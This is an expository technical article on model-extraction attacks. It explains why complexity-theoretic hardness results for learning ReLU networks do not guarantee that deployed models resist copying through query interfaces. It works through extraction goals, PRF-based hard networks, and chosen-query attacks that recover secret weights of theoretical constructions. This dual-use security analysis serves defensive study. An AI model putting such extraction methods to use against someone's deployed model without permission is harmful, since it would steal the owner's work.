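# Why worst-case hardness of learning fails to protect trained models from extraction

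## What a hardness proof promises and what an attacker wants

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the parameters on its own servers, while customers send inputs through an interface and get outputs back, often paying per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can pose as a customer and use these exchanges to build a substitute for the original, called the victim model. Some attackers want a free replacement for a model that was expensive to train. Others want a copy they can study in private, to find inputs that fool the original or to learn whose data it was trained on.

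Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, appears to offer the owner some comfort. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can learn every neural network of certain kinds, even if the algorithm may choose its own queries. It is natural to conclude that a network behind an interface is safe from copying. That conclusion doesn't follow, and to see why one needs to be precise about both the theorems and the attacks. (Theory has no ready replacement for it either: Zhao and colleagues judge existing frameworks insufficient for quantifying the limits of extraction.)

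### A network with two units

Most of the theorems, and many of the attacks, concern ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs max(0, z), where z is the result. So the unit passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two units:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$$

When x is below 0, both units output zero and so does the network. Between 0 and 1, only the left-hand unit is active, and f(x) = x. Above 1, the two slopes cancel and f(x) stays at 1. The graph is a ramp between two flat stretches, with one kink per unit. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear, though a large one can have an enormous number of pieces.

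An attacker who can see f(x) exactly could query points along the line, find the kinks, and work out a pair of units that produces them. Those units need not have the original weights, because 2·max(0, x/2) is the same function as max(0, x). *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, does not change the network's behaviour. Reordering the units doesn't change it either. So no number of queries can identify the original weights, and the most an attacker can hope for is a network that computes the same function.

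### What the interface reveals

In the usual theory of learning, the learner receives random labelled examples. An attacker on a model has query access, meaning that the attacker chooses the inputs. How much each query yields depends on the interface, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels:

- the most likely label only;
- that label with its confidence score;
- the labels and scores of the k most likely classes;
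- the scores of all classes;
- the logits, which are the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities.

Suppose a bank uses the two-unit network to decide on loans and approves an application whenever f(x) exceeds 1/2. An attacker who sees the raw value of f(x) can find the ramp and both kinks, but one who sees only the labels can find just the single switch at x = 0.5, which infinitely many different networks share.

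Exact recovery is harder when the model outputs only labels, though how much harder is still a research question. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) compare extraction to recovering a block cipher's secret key by submitting inputs to the cipher. They point out that observing a unit switch on or off can become exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, so label-only extraction does not always take polynomial time. They also propose a way around part of this difficulty.

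### Three goals, from hardest to easiest

The most demanding goal is functionally equivalent extraction, in which the copy must give the same output as the victim on every input, including inputs no customer would ever send.

Fidelity is a weaker demand. Fix a distribution D of inputs, for instance the photographs that customers actually upload. The fidelity of a copy is then

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\text{copy's label for } x = \text{victim's label for } x\right].$$

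A faithful copy reproduces the victim's mistakes too. If every customer of the two-unit network sends a value between 2 and 10, a copy that always outputs 1 has perfect fidelity on that distribution. But its output differs from the network's at x = 0, so it is not functionally equivalent.

Task accuracy is the easiest goal. It is the probability that the copy's label is the *true* label, regardless of what the victim predicts. The victim is useful only as a source of labels, and the copy may be more accurate than the victim. Fidelity and accuracy differ whenever the victim is imperfect. If the victim mislabels one input in ten, a perfectly accurate copy agrees with it on only nine inputs in ten, because perfect fidelity would require repeating the victim's mistakes.

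An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how much these goals differ in practice. They trained copies of a classifier for small images of clothing, using the victim model's labels and assuming the attacker knew a lot about how the owner had trained it. Copies that also shared the victim's random starting weights and order of training examples agreed with it on 93.7% of test images, and copies with different randomness agreed on 93.4%. On uniformly random inputs, which look like static, agreement was only 65.7% and 60.2% respectively. Either kind of copy would satisfy an attacker who wants to sort clothing, but both fall far short of functional equivalence, so a single verdict on whether the model "can be extracted" would be an odd way to report these results.

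### What "hard to learn" means

The standard definition of efficient learning is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, use a version for networks with numerical outputs. Let H be a class of functions on n inputs, such as all ReLU networks of a certain depth and size. An algorithm L efficiently learns H with error at most ε if

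- for every target f in H,
- and for every input distribution D,
- L receives examples (x, f(x)) with x sampled from D, runs in time polynomial in n, and with high probability outputs a predictor h such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[(h(x) - f(x))^2\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

Daniely and Vardi set ε to 1/10 and require success with probability at least 9/10. In extraction, f is the victim and h is the copy. Because the error is averaged over D, even success is closer to high fidelity than to functional equivalence.

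A hardness theorem is the negation of this: for each efficient algorithm L, there is *some* target f in H and *some* distribution D on which L fails. Under this worst-case hardness, L can still succeed on nearly all the networks in the class, and on the hard network too under a different distribution of inputs.

The hard target must also change from one algorithm to the next, because for any single network there is a program that ignores its data and prints that network's weights. This program "learns" the network perfectly without a single query. So only a class of networks, not an individual network, can be hard to learn in this sense.

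Average-case hardness is a stronger property. It means that no efficient algorithm can learn most of the networks whose weights are drawn from a fixed probability distribution. This is closer to what a model's owner needs, but it applies only to networks drawn from that distribution or networks that resemble them. Daniely and Vardi contrast arbitrary weights, which a prover can choose freely, with natural weights, which have properties typical of random draws.

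Both definitions also apply to a learner with query access. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the learner may request f(x) at any point x, and an efficient learner needs only polynomially many requests and polynomial time. For extraction, the relevant hardness results are those that hold against such a learner, because attackers choose their inputs.

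### Pseudorandom functions and statistical queries

The strongest hardness results for query access use pseudorandom functions (PRFs), which come from cryptography. A PRF has a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient observer can tell the PRF from a function whose output for each new input is decided by a coin flip, even after querying it at many points of the observer's choice.

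No efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function (PRF) from queries. If one could, it would give a way to distinguish a PRF with an unknown random key from a truly random function. A tester could let the algorithm query the unknown function and build a copy, then check the copy on a fresh input. The copy would be right half the time if the function were truly random, and noticeably more often if it were a PRF. The definition of a PRF rules out any such efficient test. Chen and colleagues use ReLU networks that compute PRFs to show that some constant-depth networks resist learning even when the learner chooses its queries freely. This hardness is average-case over the random key, but the average covers only networks built to compute PRFs.

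Other theorems restrict the learner instead. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm specifies a quantity that depends on an input and its label, and receives the average of that quantity over the data, to within a tolerance τ. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, is close to this form because it works with averages over batches of examples.

A problem can be very hard for SQ algorithms and still offer no protection against extraction. In the parity problem, there is a secret set S of positions in a string of d bits, and the label is 1 when the string has an odd number of ones in those positions. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so averages barely help to distinguish one candidate from another. An SQ algorithm with tolerance τ needs on the order of $2^d\tau^2$ queries even to tell parity labels from random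 ones, which is around $10^{24}$ for d = 100 and τ = 0.001. But a learner that sees individual examples can treat each one as a linear equation and solve for S by Gaussian elimination. An attacker who can choose the queries doesn't even need to solve equations. If the attacker submits a string whose only 1 is in position i, the label is 1 exactly when i is in S, so 100 queries are enough to recover all of S.

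Chen and colleagues call their own parity-based bound "somewhat unconvincing" because a method outside the SQ model learns the same networks. They then give a second proof based on a problem that cryptographers believe is hard for every kind of algorithm.

### The tempting inference

The reasoning that would protect a deployed model goes like this:

1. A class of networks is hard to learn, even from freely chosen queries.
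2. The deployed model belongs to that class.
3. Therefore the deployed model is hard to copy.

Premise (1) depends on unproved assumptions, such as the hardness of Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors. That assumption remains reasonably credible. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the AI company Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some structured relatives of LWE, but no better attack of any kind on the unstructured problems.

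Hardness assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logical puzzle, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI had announced a refutation the day before. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm achieving OpenAI's main bound is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Such theorems describe how the required computation grows with problem size, while a deployed model has one fixed size. Neither a hardness theorem nor its refutation therefore determines how much computation an attack on that model would take.

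Even if we grant premises (1) and (2), the conclusion does not follow. Premise (1) implies that some hard network exists for each algorithm, but premise (2) gives no reason to think that the deployed model is one of them.

Factoring is a familiar setting for the same mistake. No known efficient method on an ordinary computer finds a factor of every large number, but a factor of a particular large number may be easy to find. For example, any 270-digit number ending in 4 is divisible by 2, and more than three quarters of all whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

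RSA-896, a challenge number, is also 270 digits long, but somebody made it by multiplying two large primes so that it would be hard to factor. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two primes after finding them with Anthropic's model Claude, and Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years. People who generate real keys also multiply two large primes, but they use longer numbers, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers the 2048-bit size still out of reach for classical computers.

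Ordinary training adjusts weights until the model does its task well, but it does not select for weights that are hard to recover. An owner who cites worst-case hardness as protection is like someone who picks a large number for other reasons and trusts that it happens to be a product of two large primes.

### Four gaps

To repair the inference, one would have to close four gaps between the learner in the theorem and the attacker at the interface.

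One difference between a hardness proof and a deployed model is where the weights come from. Someone proving hardness may choose weights that encode a cipher, or draw them at random from a convenient distribution. A deployed model gets its weights from training on real data, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. An average-case hardness result would apply to the deployed model only if it held for that distribution.

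The inputs differ too. A PAC hardness proof may use any input distribution that defeats the learner, and Chen and colleagues measure error on Gaussian noise, whereas customers send photographs and sentences. Jagielski and colleagues observe that such data tends to occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the input space, which makes fidelity on it significantly easier to reach than functional equivalence.

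How exact the copy must be matters just as much. A network that outputs zero everywhere except in a tiny secret region is very hard to copy exactly, but a constant zero matches it almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues use different error thresholds within one paper. Their SQ bound applies to learners that must push their error below a level that shrinks as the number of inputs grows, while their bound for learners with free queries already holds at a fixed error of 1/16. Many thieves want only task accuracy, which neither threshold measures.

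Finally, a real attacker may start with more knowledge than the learner in a hardness theorem, who knows only which class the target belongs to. The attacker may know the architecture and the task, and may have plenty of suitable unlabelled data. Jagielski and colleagues add that a distilled version of the victim (a model trained on its outputs) may be public, or the owner may have started from a public pretrained model. An attacker who starts from that same pretrained model only has to find what the owner changed, and a theorem about a learner that starts from scratch sets no lower limit on how much work that takes.

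## Networks designed to be hard to extract

To prove that learning is hard in the worst case, theorists construct hard-to-learn networks by hand. How much protection these networks offer depends on the attacker's goal, because some are infeasible to copy exactly but trivial to imitate.

### One small box in a large space

Jagielski and colleagues describe a family of small networks that output zero on almost every input. The building block is a "tent" made of three ReLU units. For an interval from a to b with midpoint m, let

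$$T(x) = \max(0, x-a) - 2\max(0, x-m) + \max(0, x-b).$$

Below a, all three units output zero. Between a and m, only max(0, x − a) is active, so T rises with slope 1. At m the slope changes to −1, and at b the graph reaches zero and stays there. The peak has height (b − a)/2, so multiplying T by 2/(b − a) gives a tent t(x) with height 1.

Now choose k features of the input, pick an interval for each, and combine the k tents:

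$$f(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; t_1(x_1) + \dots + t_k(x_k) - (k-1)\bigr).$$

No tent exceeds 1, so the sum can exceed k − 1 only if every tent is above zero. That requires all k features to lie inside their intervals. The intervals form a k-dimensional box, and f equals 1 at the centre of the box and zero everywhere outside it. The network needs only 3k hidden units and an output unit. (The printed proof scales each tent by 1/(b − a), which is half of what it needs and would make the network zero everywhere for k ≥ 2. With the factor used here, the argument works.)

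Suppose each feature can take p different values. For a pixel stored in 8 bits, p = 256. Dividing the range of each feature into p equal intervals, one around each allowed value, gives p^k boxes that don't overlap, and each box defines a different network. The attacker knows everything about the construction except which box the owner chose. A query that returns zero rules out at most one box, so in the worst case the attacker needs about p^k queries.

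For k = 3, that is 256³, or about 16.8 million queries, which would take less than five hours at a thousand queries per second. For k = 10, the network has only 30 hidden units, but the attack would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ queries, which would take 38 billion years at a million queries per second.

This bound requires no cryptographic assumption and holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. If the owner picks the box at random, an attacker who makes n queries finds it with probability at most n/p^k, so nearly every network in the family is hard to extract.

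But these networks are very easy to imitate. A copy that outputs zero everywhere agrees with the victim on all but a fraction p^−k of uniformly random inputs. For k = 3, they disagree on one input in 16.8 million.

Customers' inputs may fall in the box more often than uniformly random ones, which would make the attacker's job easier. An attacker who can sample from the customers' distribution could submit 500 such inputs. If at least 1% of the distribution lies in the box, the chance of hitting it is more than 99%, and a single non-zero answer identifies the box. If less than 1% lies there, the all-zero copy already has fidelity above 99%. The construction therefore prevents functionally equivalent extraction but not weaker forms of extraction.

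Valiant (1984) observed in *A Theory of the Learnable* that if a function is true at just one point, a learner who can only ask about points of its choice must search exponentially many of them. Valiant's model therefore also gives the learner typical examples on which the function is true. An attacker may similarly have a supply of realistic inputs.

### Checking a finished copy

Even with the weights of both the victim and the copy, an attacker may find it infeasible to confirm that the two compute the same function. Jagielski and colleagues prove this by a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

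Take whole numbers v₁, …, v_d and a target S. Let the network's inputs be strings of d bits, where a 1 in position i means "include vᵢ". The weighted sum v·x is then the total of the chosen numbers. Feed this total into a tent that is non-zero only between S − 1/2 and S + 1/2:

$$g(x) = \max(0, v\cdot x - S + \tfrac12) - 2\max(0, v\cdot x - S) + \max(0, v\cdot x - S - \tfrac12).$$

If a subset of the numbers adds up to S, the network g outputs 1/2 on the string that marks that subset. Otherwise g outputs zero on every string. For the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 16 with target 21, g outputs 1/2 on the string 0101, because 5 + 16 = 21. With target 20, it outputs zero on all sixteen strings.

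The network g is functionally equivalent to a network that always outputs zero exactly when the subset-sum problem has no solution. A fast method for checking the equivalence of any two networks would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly. Subset sum is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

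This reduction limits an attacker's ability to prove that a copy is perfect, but it doesn't prevent the attacker from obtaining a perfect copy. It is also a worst-case result, and many subset-sum problems, such as those with small numbers, are easy to solve.

Fidelity is much easier to check. If the copy and the victim agree on 300 random inputs from the relevant distribution, the attacker can be about 95% confident that the two models disagree on less than 1% of it. From both constructions, Jagielski and colleagues conclude only that any efficient attack claiming functional equivalence must make assumptions that exclude such networks.

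### Making the output unpredictable

To defeat imitation as well, a network's output must be hard to predict on most inputs. Pseudorandom functions have this property. Suppose an attacker can see a cipher's encryption of any message they choose, but still cannot find a program that even approximately computes the encryption function. Valiant pointed out in the same 1984 article that this is equivalent to the function not being learnable. If ciphers this strong exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

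Valiant called this "circumstantial evidence from cryptography", though the article also cites a recent proof that general circuits are unlearnable if factoring is intractable. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, later summarised work by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali as showing that not everything with a small circuit is efficiently learnable, provided that one-way functions exist. (A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert.)

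For PRFs, the reason is the one given earlier: a successful learner would serve as a test that tells a PRF from a truly random function. The test needs a clear gap in accuracy between the two, and a learner could narrow the gap by memorising a random function's answers to its queries. But memorising barely helps. On 128-bit inputs, the expected accuracy on a random function after q queries is at most

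$$\frac12 + \frac{q}{2^{129}},$$

which exceeds one half by about 10⁻²⁷ for a trillion queries. Even a learner whose copies of a PRF were right on only 60% of inputs would therefore give it away.

What remains is to write a PRF as a ReLU network. Some PRFs have circuits consisting of a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, where each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The two-unit ramp from the previous section can do the work of such a gate. For example, if z is the number of ones among three bits, then

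$$\max(0, z-1) - \max(0, z-2)$$

equals 0 for z = 0 or 1, and equals 1 for z = 2 or 3. That is a majority vote. Replacing every gate in this way turns a circuit with L layers into a ReLU network with L hidden layers.

### From bit strings to real numbers

A pseudorandom function is secure against queries on bit strings, but a neural network that computes one also accepts other real numbers. The functions max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 1) agree at x = 0 and x = 1 but differ at x = 0.5. An attacker who submits fractions might therefore learn more about the key than queries on bit strings would reveal.

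Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, showed how to move hard functions from bit strings to real inputs. They proved that depth-three ReLU networks are hard to learn from random examples with Gaussian inputs. The proof relies on an assumption about local pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, with each output bit depending on only a constant number of input bits.

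Chen and colleagues adapted this construction, known as the Daniely–Vardi lift, to learners that choose their queries. The lift reads each real number in the input z as a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and sign(z) denotes the resulting bit string. Ideally, the network would compute f(sign(z)), but the sign function jumps at zero and a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions. The network therefore uses a steep ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from −δ to δ. Between those two values, the ramp passes fractions to the PRF circuit.

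The lift deals with this by silencing the network near the band. A second small piece of network computes a penalty for each coordinate, equal to 1 when the coordinate is within δ of zero, equal to 0 when it is more than 2δ away, and falling linearly in between. Let bad(z) be the sum of the penalties. The whole network then satisfies

$$F(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(f(\mathrm{sign}(z)) - \mathrm{bad}(z)\bigr).$$

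If any coordinate lies in the band, bad(z) is at least 1 while the PRF part is at most 1, so the output is zero. If none does, the ramp and the sign function agree and the formula also holds.

With δ = 0.01, the penalty at z = (0.8, −1.3) is zero and the network outputs f(1, 0). At (0.8, 0.005), it outputs zero whatever the key is. At (0.8, 0.015), the penalty is 1/2, so the output is 1/2 if f(1, 1) = 1 and zero otherwise. The attacker learns at most the value of f on one bit string from each of these inputs.

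The proof works because anyone can compute bad(z) without the key. Someone with access only to the PRF on bit strings can therefore answer any real-valued query to F by looking up f(sign(z)) and subtracting the penalty. If an efficient learner could copy F from real-valued queries, running it on these simulated answers would produce an efficient learner for the PRF, which cannot exist.

The silenced region can be tiny: with 100 inputs and δ = 0.00001, fewer than 0.2% of Gaussian inputs have any coordinate within 2δ of zero. Making it this small requires a steep ramp with large weights, but the weights grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. With no limit on the weights, the problem would have been easy for the theorists, since a network could then approximate the sign function as closely as one likes.

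Chen and colleagues' theorem is the strongest obstacle to extraction considered so far. If a ReLU network with L hidden layers can compute a pseudorandom function (PRF), then no efficient learner can copy every network with L + 2 hidden layers to within a mean squared error of 1/16 on Gaussian inputs, even if the learner can query any input it chooses.

Rounding the copy's output to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, lets us express the threshold as fidelity. Where the victim's output is 0 or 1, rounding gives the wrong bit only if the copy is off by at least 1/2, a squared error of at least 1/4. A mean squared error of 1/16 therefore allows a wrong bit on at most a quarter of inputs. So the theorem rules out even a copy with roughly 75% fidelity, and a constant guess already achieves about 50%.

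The theorem rules out functional equivalence and fidelity. It also rules out task accuracy, because the network's only task is to compute the PRF. This result depends on the input distribution. If customers' inputs had only a million different sign patterns, an attacker could query one input for each pattern and store the answers. Gaussian inputs prevent this because a hundred coordinates produce about 10³⁰ equally likely patterns.

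The required depth depends on the assumption. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption, there are PRFs with four layers of threshold gates, so the theorem applies to networks with six hidden layers. DDH states that, in certain groups, someone who sees the powers g^a and g^b of an element g cannot efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element. Learning with Errors also gives constant-depth PRFs, but Chen and colleagues do not specify the constant.

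The choice matters if attackers ever have large quantum computers. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) points out that standard instances of DDH are vulnerable to quantum algorithms, whereas cryptographers believe Learning with Errors is not.

An efficient algorithm can learn any network with one hidden layer from queries. Closing the gap between these networks and the deeper ones designed to be hard to extract would probably require progress on the old open question of whether circuits with only three layers of threshold gates can compute pseudorandom functions.

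### Shallower networks and random examples

Much shallower networks can be hard to learn when the learner receives random examples instead of choosing its queries. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves this for networks with a single hidden layer when the labels are slightly noisy.

Their hard network computes a triangle wave φ that repeats every unit, rising and falling between −1/4 and 1/4. On any bounded interval, a single layer of ReLU units can reproduce this wave exactly. The network's output is

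$$f(x) = \varphi(\gamma\, w\cdot x),$$

where w is a secret direction of length 1 and γ is at least 2√d for d inputs. Because γ is large, a typical Gaussian input lands many periods away from zero, and a guess at w that is slightly off produces predictions that are out of step with the wave. Each label also carries Gaussian noise, whose size may shrink as any fixed power of 1/d.

Li and colleagues show that beating a constant prediction by even a small margin is infeasible. An efficient learner that did so could be turned into an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers widely believe no such algorithm exists.

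An attacker with query access can extract this network in d queries, one for each coordinate. The wave is a straight line near zero, where φ(u) = u. For each coordinate i, the attacker sets that coordinate to 1/(4γ) and all others to zero. The network then outputs wᵢ/4, which gives the attacker component wᵢ of the secret direction. If the interface adds fresh noise to each answer, the attacker can repeat the query and average the answers.

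Two networks with the same architecture can differ in how hard they are to learn, because hardness depends on the weights as well as on the learner's access. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning one-hidden-layer networks whose units have no biases and whose output weights are all positive. The algorithm works from random examples, even with noisy labels, and answers a question that Chen and colleagues had listed as open. A positive sum of ReLU units can only bend upwards, so it cannot form a wave. The hard network of Li and colleagues needs biases and output weights of both signs.

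With two hidden layers, hardness no longer requires noise. Chen and colleagues had shown this under an assumption about rounding that no one had proved from standard lattice problems for an unlimited number of examples. Qian gives a variant based on worst-case lattice problems. It uses a *weak* PRF, which only has to look random on randomly drawn inputs. The input is a matrix M with entries from 0 to q − 1, for a prime q, and the label is a rounded function of the product of M and a secret key s.

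Here "weak" means that the theorem covers only random examples, so it doesn't rule out extraction by an attacker who chooses the inputs. Suppose an attacker submits a matrix that is zero outside its first row r. By Qian's formula, the label is 0 if r·s is divisible by q, and q − 1 otherwise. The attacker can find the ratio between two entries of the key s in about q queries by trying rows with two non-zero entries. Repeating this gives the whole key up to a common factor, and there are only q − 1 factors to try. The attack is efficient because q grows polynomially.

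### What the average over keys covers

PRF hardness is average-case over the random key, so it doesn't come from just a few hard keys. A learner that copied 1% of the networks perfectly and guessed at random on the rest would have an average accuracy of 50.5%, which is still too high for a secure PRF. Nearly every key of a secure PRF therefore gives a network that resists extraction.

The theorem's distribution of weights does not carry over to deployed models. Its networks are built by fixing a circuit, drawing a key uniformly at random, and writing that key into the weights of the corresponding network. The other weights are set to implement the gates and the lift. Ordinary training does not draw a cryptographic key or build a circuit around one.

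A 128-bit key gives about 3 × 10³⁸ PRF networks, but each is a single point in a continuous space of weights. Weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution would match one of them with probability zero, even counting the rescaled versions of each network, which form thin surfaces in that space. Hardness for random weights therefore needs a separate proof, and an owner who wants the protection of a PRF would have to build one into the network deliberately.

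## Random weights and the order in which weights and inputs are chosen

Several groups have asked whether learning stays hard when the weights come from a random draw and not from a designer. Their answers look contradictory. A theorem from 2020 implies that most random networks with a single hidden layer are hard to learn, while one from 2023 gives an efficient algorithm for most random networks of any fixed depth. The two are compatible, because in the 2020 theorem an adversary picks the inputs after seeing the weights, and in the 2023 theorem the inputs come first. Other results differ in depth, or in what access the learner has. (Depth in these papers counts layers of weights, so a depth-2 network has one hidden layer.)

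### Random weights, hostile inputs

The 2020 theorem is the main result of Daniely and Vardi on natural weights. Their networks compute

$$h(x) = \mathrm{clip}\Bigl(\sum_i \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x)\Bigr),$$

where clip cuts off the sum at 1. With n inputs there are on the order of log² n hidden units, or roughly 50 for a thousand inputs. Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution, from a uniform distribution on an interval, or from a fair coin flip between r and −r. For all three, no efficient algorithm can learn a randomly drawn network with probability 3/4 if it has to cope with every input distribution. This covers every kind of algorithm, not only gradient descent.

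If at least 90% of random networks share a feature, such as weight vectors that point in well-separated directions, that feature is not enough to make learning easy. Suppose an algorithm learned every network that has the feature with a success rate of 90%. It would then learn a random network with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is more than 3/4 and contradicts the theorem.

The theorem assumes that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute. A K-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of K chosen variables has the value specified for it in that clause. When there are many more clauses than variables, a random formula almost certainly has no solution. The task is to distinguish random formulas from ones that have a solution, and it gets easier as the number of clauses grows. For K = 3 and n variables, the best algorithms known in 2020 needed around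 n^1.5 clauses. The theorem assumes that for any fixed power of n, there is a K for which no polynomial-time algorithm can do the task with that many clauses.

The proof moves a designed network's structure from the weights into the inputs. This is easiest to see in the convolutional version, where one short list of weights (the filter) acts on successive patches of the input. Daniely and Vardi show that such networks are hard to learn even when the filter contains only 1s and −1s. They then disguise the filter by multiplying each weight by a random number and dividing the matching input by the same number. For example, the filter (1, −1) turns a patch (x₁, x₂) into the sum x₁ − x₂. If the random numbers are 0.5 and −2, the new filter is (0.5, 2), the new patch is (2x₁, −x₂/2), and the sum is still x₁ − x₂.

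The random numbers are as likely to be negative as positive, so the new filter has the same distribution whatever the original signs were. Anyone can rescale the examples this way without knowing the filter. An algorithm that learned random filters would therefore learn the designed ones too.

The weights are now random, but the inputs fit them more closely than is likely by chance. An input coordinate is large where its weight is small, and comparing the signs of the two reveals the original filter.

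### Who chooses last

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi reverse the order in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023). They fix an input distribution, then draw the weights at random, and require the learner to succeed on average over the draw.

The order in which the network and the input distribution are chosen can greatly affect how often a learner fails. In a toy example with 100 numbered networks and 100 numbered input distributions, a learner fails only when the two numbers match. If an adversary sees the network before picking the distribution, it can make the learner fail every time. If the distribution is chosen first and the network is then drawn uniformly at random, the same learner succeeds 99 times in 100.

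Neither order quite describes a deployed model. The owner can't tailor customers' inputs to the weights to frustrate a copier, so the adversary of the 2020 theorem has no obvious counterpart. But the weights aren't independent of the inputs either, because the owner trained them on similar data. The 2023 order seems closer to practice, though it leaves out training.

### Replacing each unit with a polynomial

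The 2023 algorithm works because a random network of fixed depth behaves like a polynomial of fixed degree on most inputs.

**One unit.** Take an input x with d coordinates whose squares average 1, and give a hidden unit independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/d. The weighted sum z = w·x is then Gaussian with variance exactly 1, whatever x is. So a polynomial only has to match the unit's response on typical Gaussian values, mostly between −3 and 3. For a ReLU, the quadratic

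$$\max(0,z) \approx 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z^2$$

has a mean squared error of about 0.011, compared with a mean square of 0.5 for the ReLU itself.

The order of choice matters because an adversary who saw w before choosing x could point x in the same direction, which makes z about √d. With 10,000 inputs, z would be about 100. At that value, the quadratic gives 2,050 while the ReLU gives 100.

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, with fresh random weights. Replacing each unit with its polynomial introduces an error, but the random output weights have mixed signs, so the errors mostly cancel. If the ReLU is scaled so that its mean square is 1, as the theorem requires, the root-mean-square error of the whole output is the same as that of one unit, which is 0.15 for the quadratic.

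The same polynomial replacement works in later layers if the layers before them are wide enough. The squares of a wide layer's outputs average close to 1, so the next layer's weighted sums are again close to Gaussian with variance 1. The error grows with depth, however, because the polynomial version passes slightly wrong values to the next layer. The bound on the error takes a square root for each additional layer. If the polynomial's mean squared error at a single unit is 10⁻⁸, the bound on the output error is, up to a constant factor, 10⁻⁴ at depth 2, 10⁻² at depth 3 and 10⁻¹ at depth 4.

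Composing polynomials multiplies their degrees. If each unit becomes a polynomial of degree k, a depth-i network, which has i − 1 hidden layers, becomes a polynomial of degree k^(i−1).

**Learning the polynomial.** A polynomial is a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as x₁x₂ or x₃². The learner computes all these products for each example and fits their coefficients, much as in linear regression. With 100 inputs, a quadratic has 5,151 coefficients. Daniely and colleagues show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network can also fit the polynomial.

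The result bounds the average error over randomly drawn networks, which implies that most of them have a small error. For example, if the average error is 0.01, at most one network in ten can have an error above 0.1.

### A polynomial with an exponent of a million

For a fixed error ε, the running time grows as a polynomial in the network's size s, which counts its inputs and units. The guarantee is

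$$s^{\,O\left(\left(14(L+1)^3/\varepsilon\right)^{(i-1)2^{i-1}}\right)},$$

where i is the depth and L is the Lipschitz constant of the activation, meaning its steepest slope. At depth 2, with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the base inside the exponent is 14 × 8 / 0.1 = 1,120. The exponent is on the order of 1,120² = 1,254,400.

Even if the hidden constant is 1, a network with 100 inputs and units in total would need 100^1,254,400 steps, a number with about 2.5 million digits. The scaled ReLU has slope √2, which raises the exponent to about 3.9 million. At depth 3, with L = 1 again, the exponent is about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Complexity theory counts this as polynomial time, but nobody could run an attack for that many steps.

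The size of the exponent does not protect models either, because it is only a very loose upper bound, which has to hold for every activation with the given slope. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one can calculate the error directly, and a polynomial of degree 4 is enough to bring it just below 0.1. With 100 inputs, that polynomial has about 4.6 million coefficients. Fitting them is a large regression but takes an ordinary amount of computing.

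Smoother activations give a smaller exponent in the general bound as well. For a sigmoid or a rounded version of the ReLU, the exponent at depth i is of order (log(14(L+1)³/ε))^(i−1). With the same L and ε and natural logarithms, this expression is about 7 at depth 2 and 49 at depth 3.

The learner gets a rough copy on one distribution, not a functionally equivalent one, and at depth 2 halving the error multiplies the exponent in the general bound by four. Daniely and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can learn random networks in time polynomial in both the size and 1/ε. When they wrote, nobody knew the answer even for a ReLU network with two hidden units, and they noted that a solution would have to go beyond polynomial approximation.

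### Random networks deeper than log n

The 2023 theorem assumes a fixed depth. If depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs, learning is hard again, at least for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, even when the inputs don't depend on the weights.

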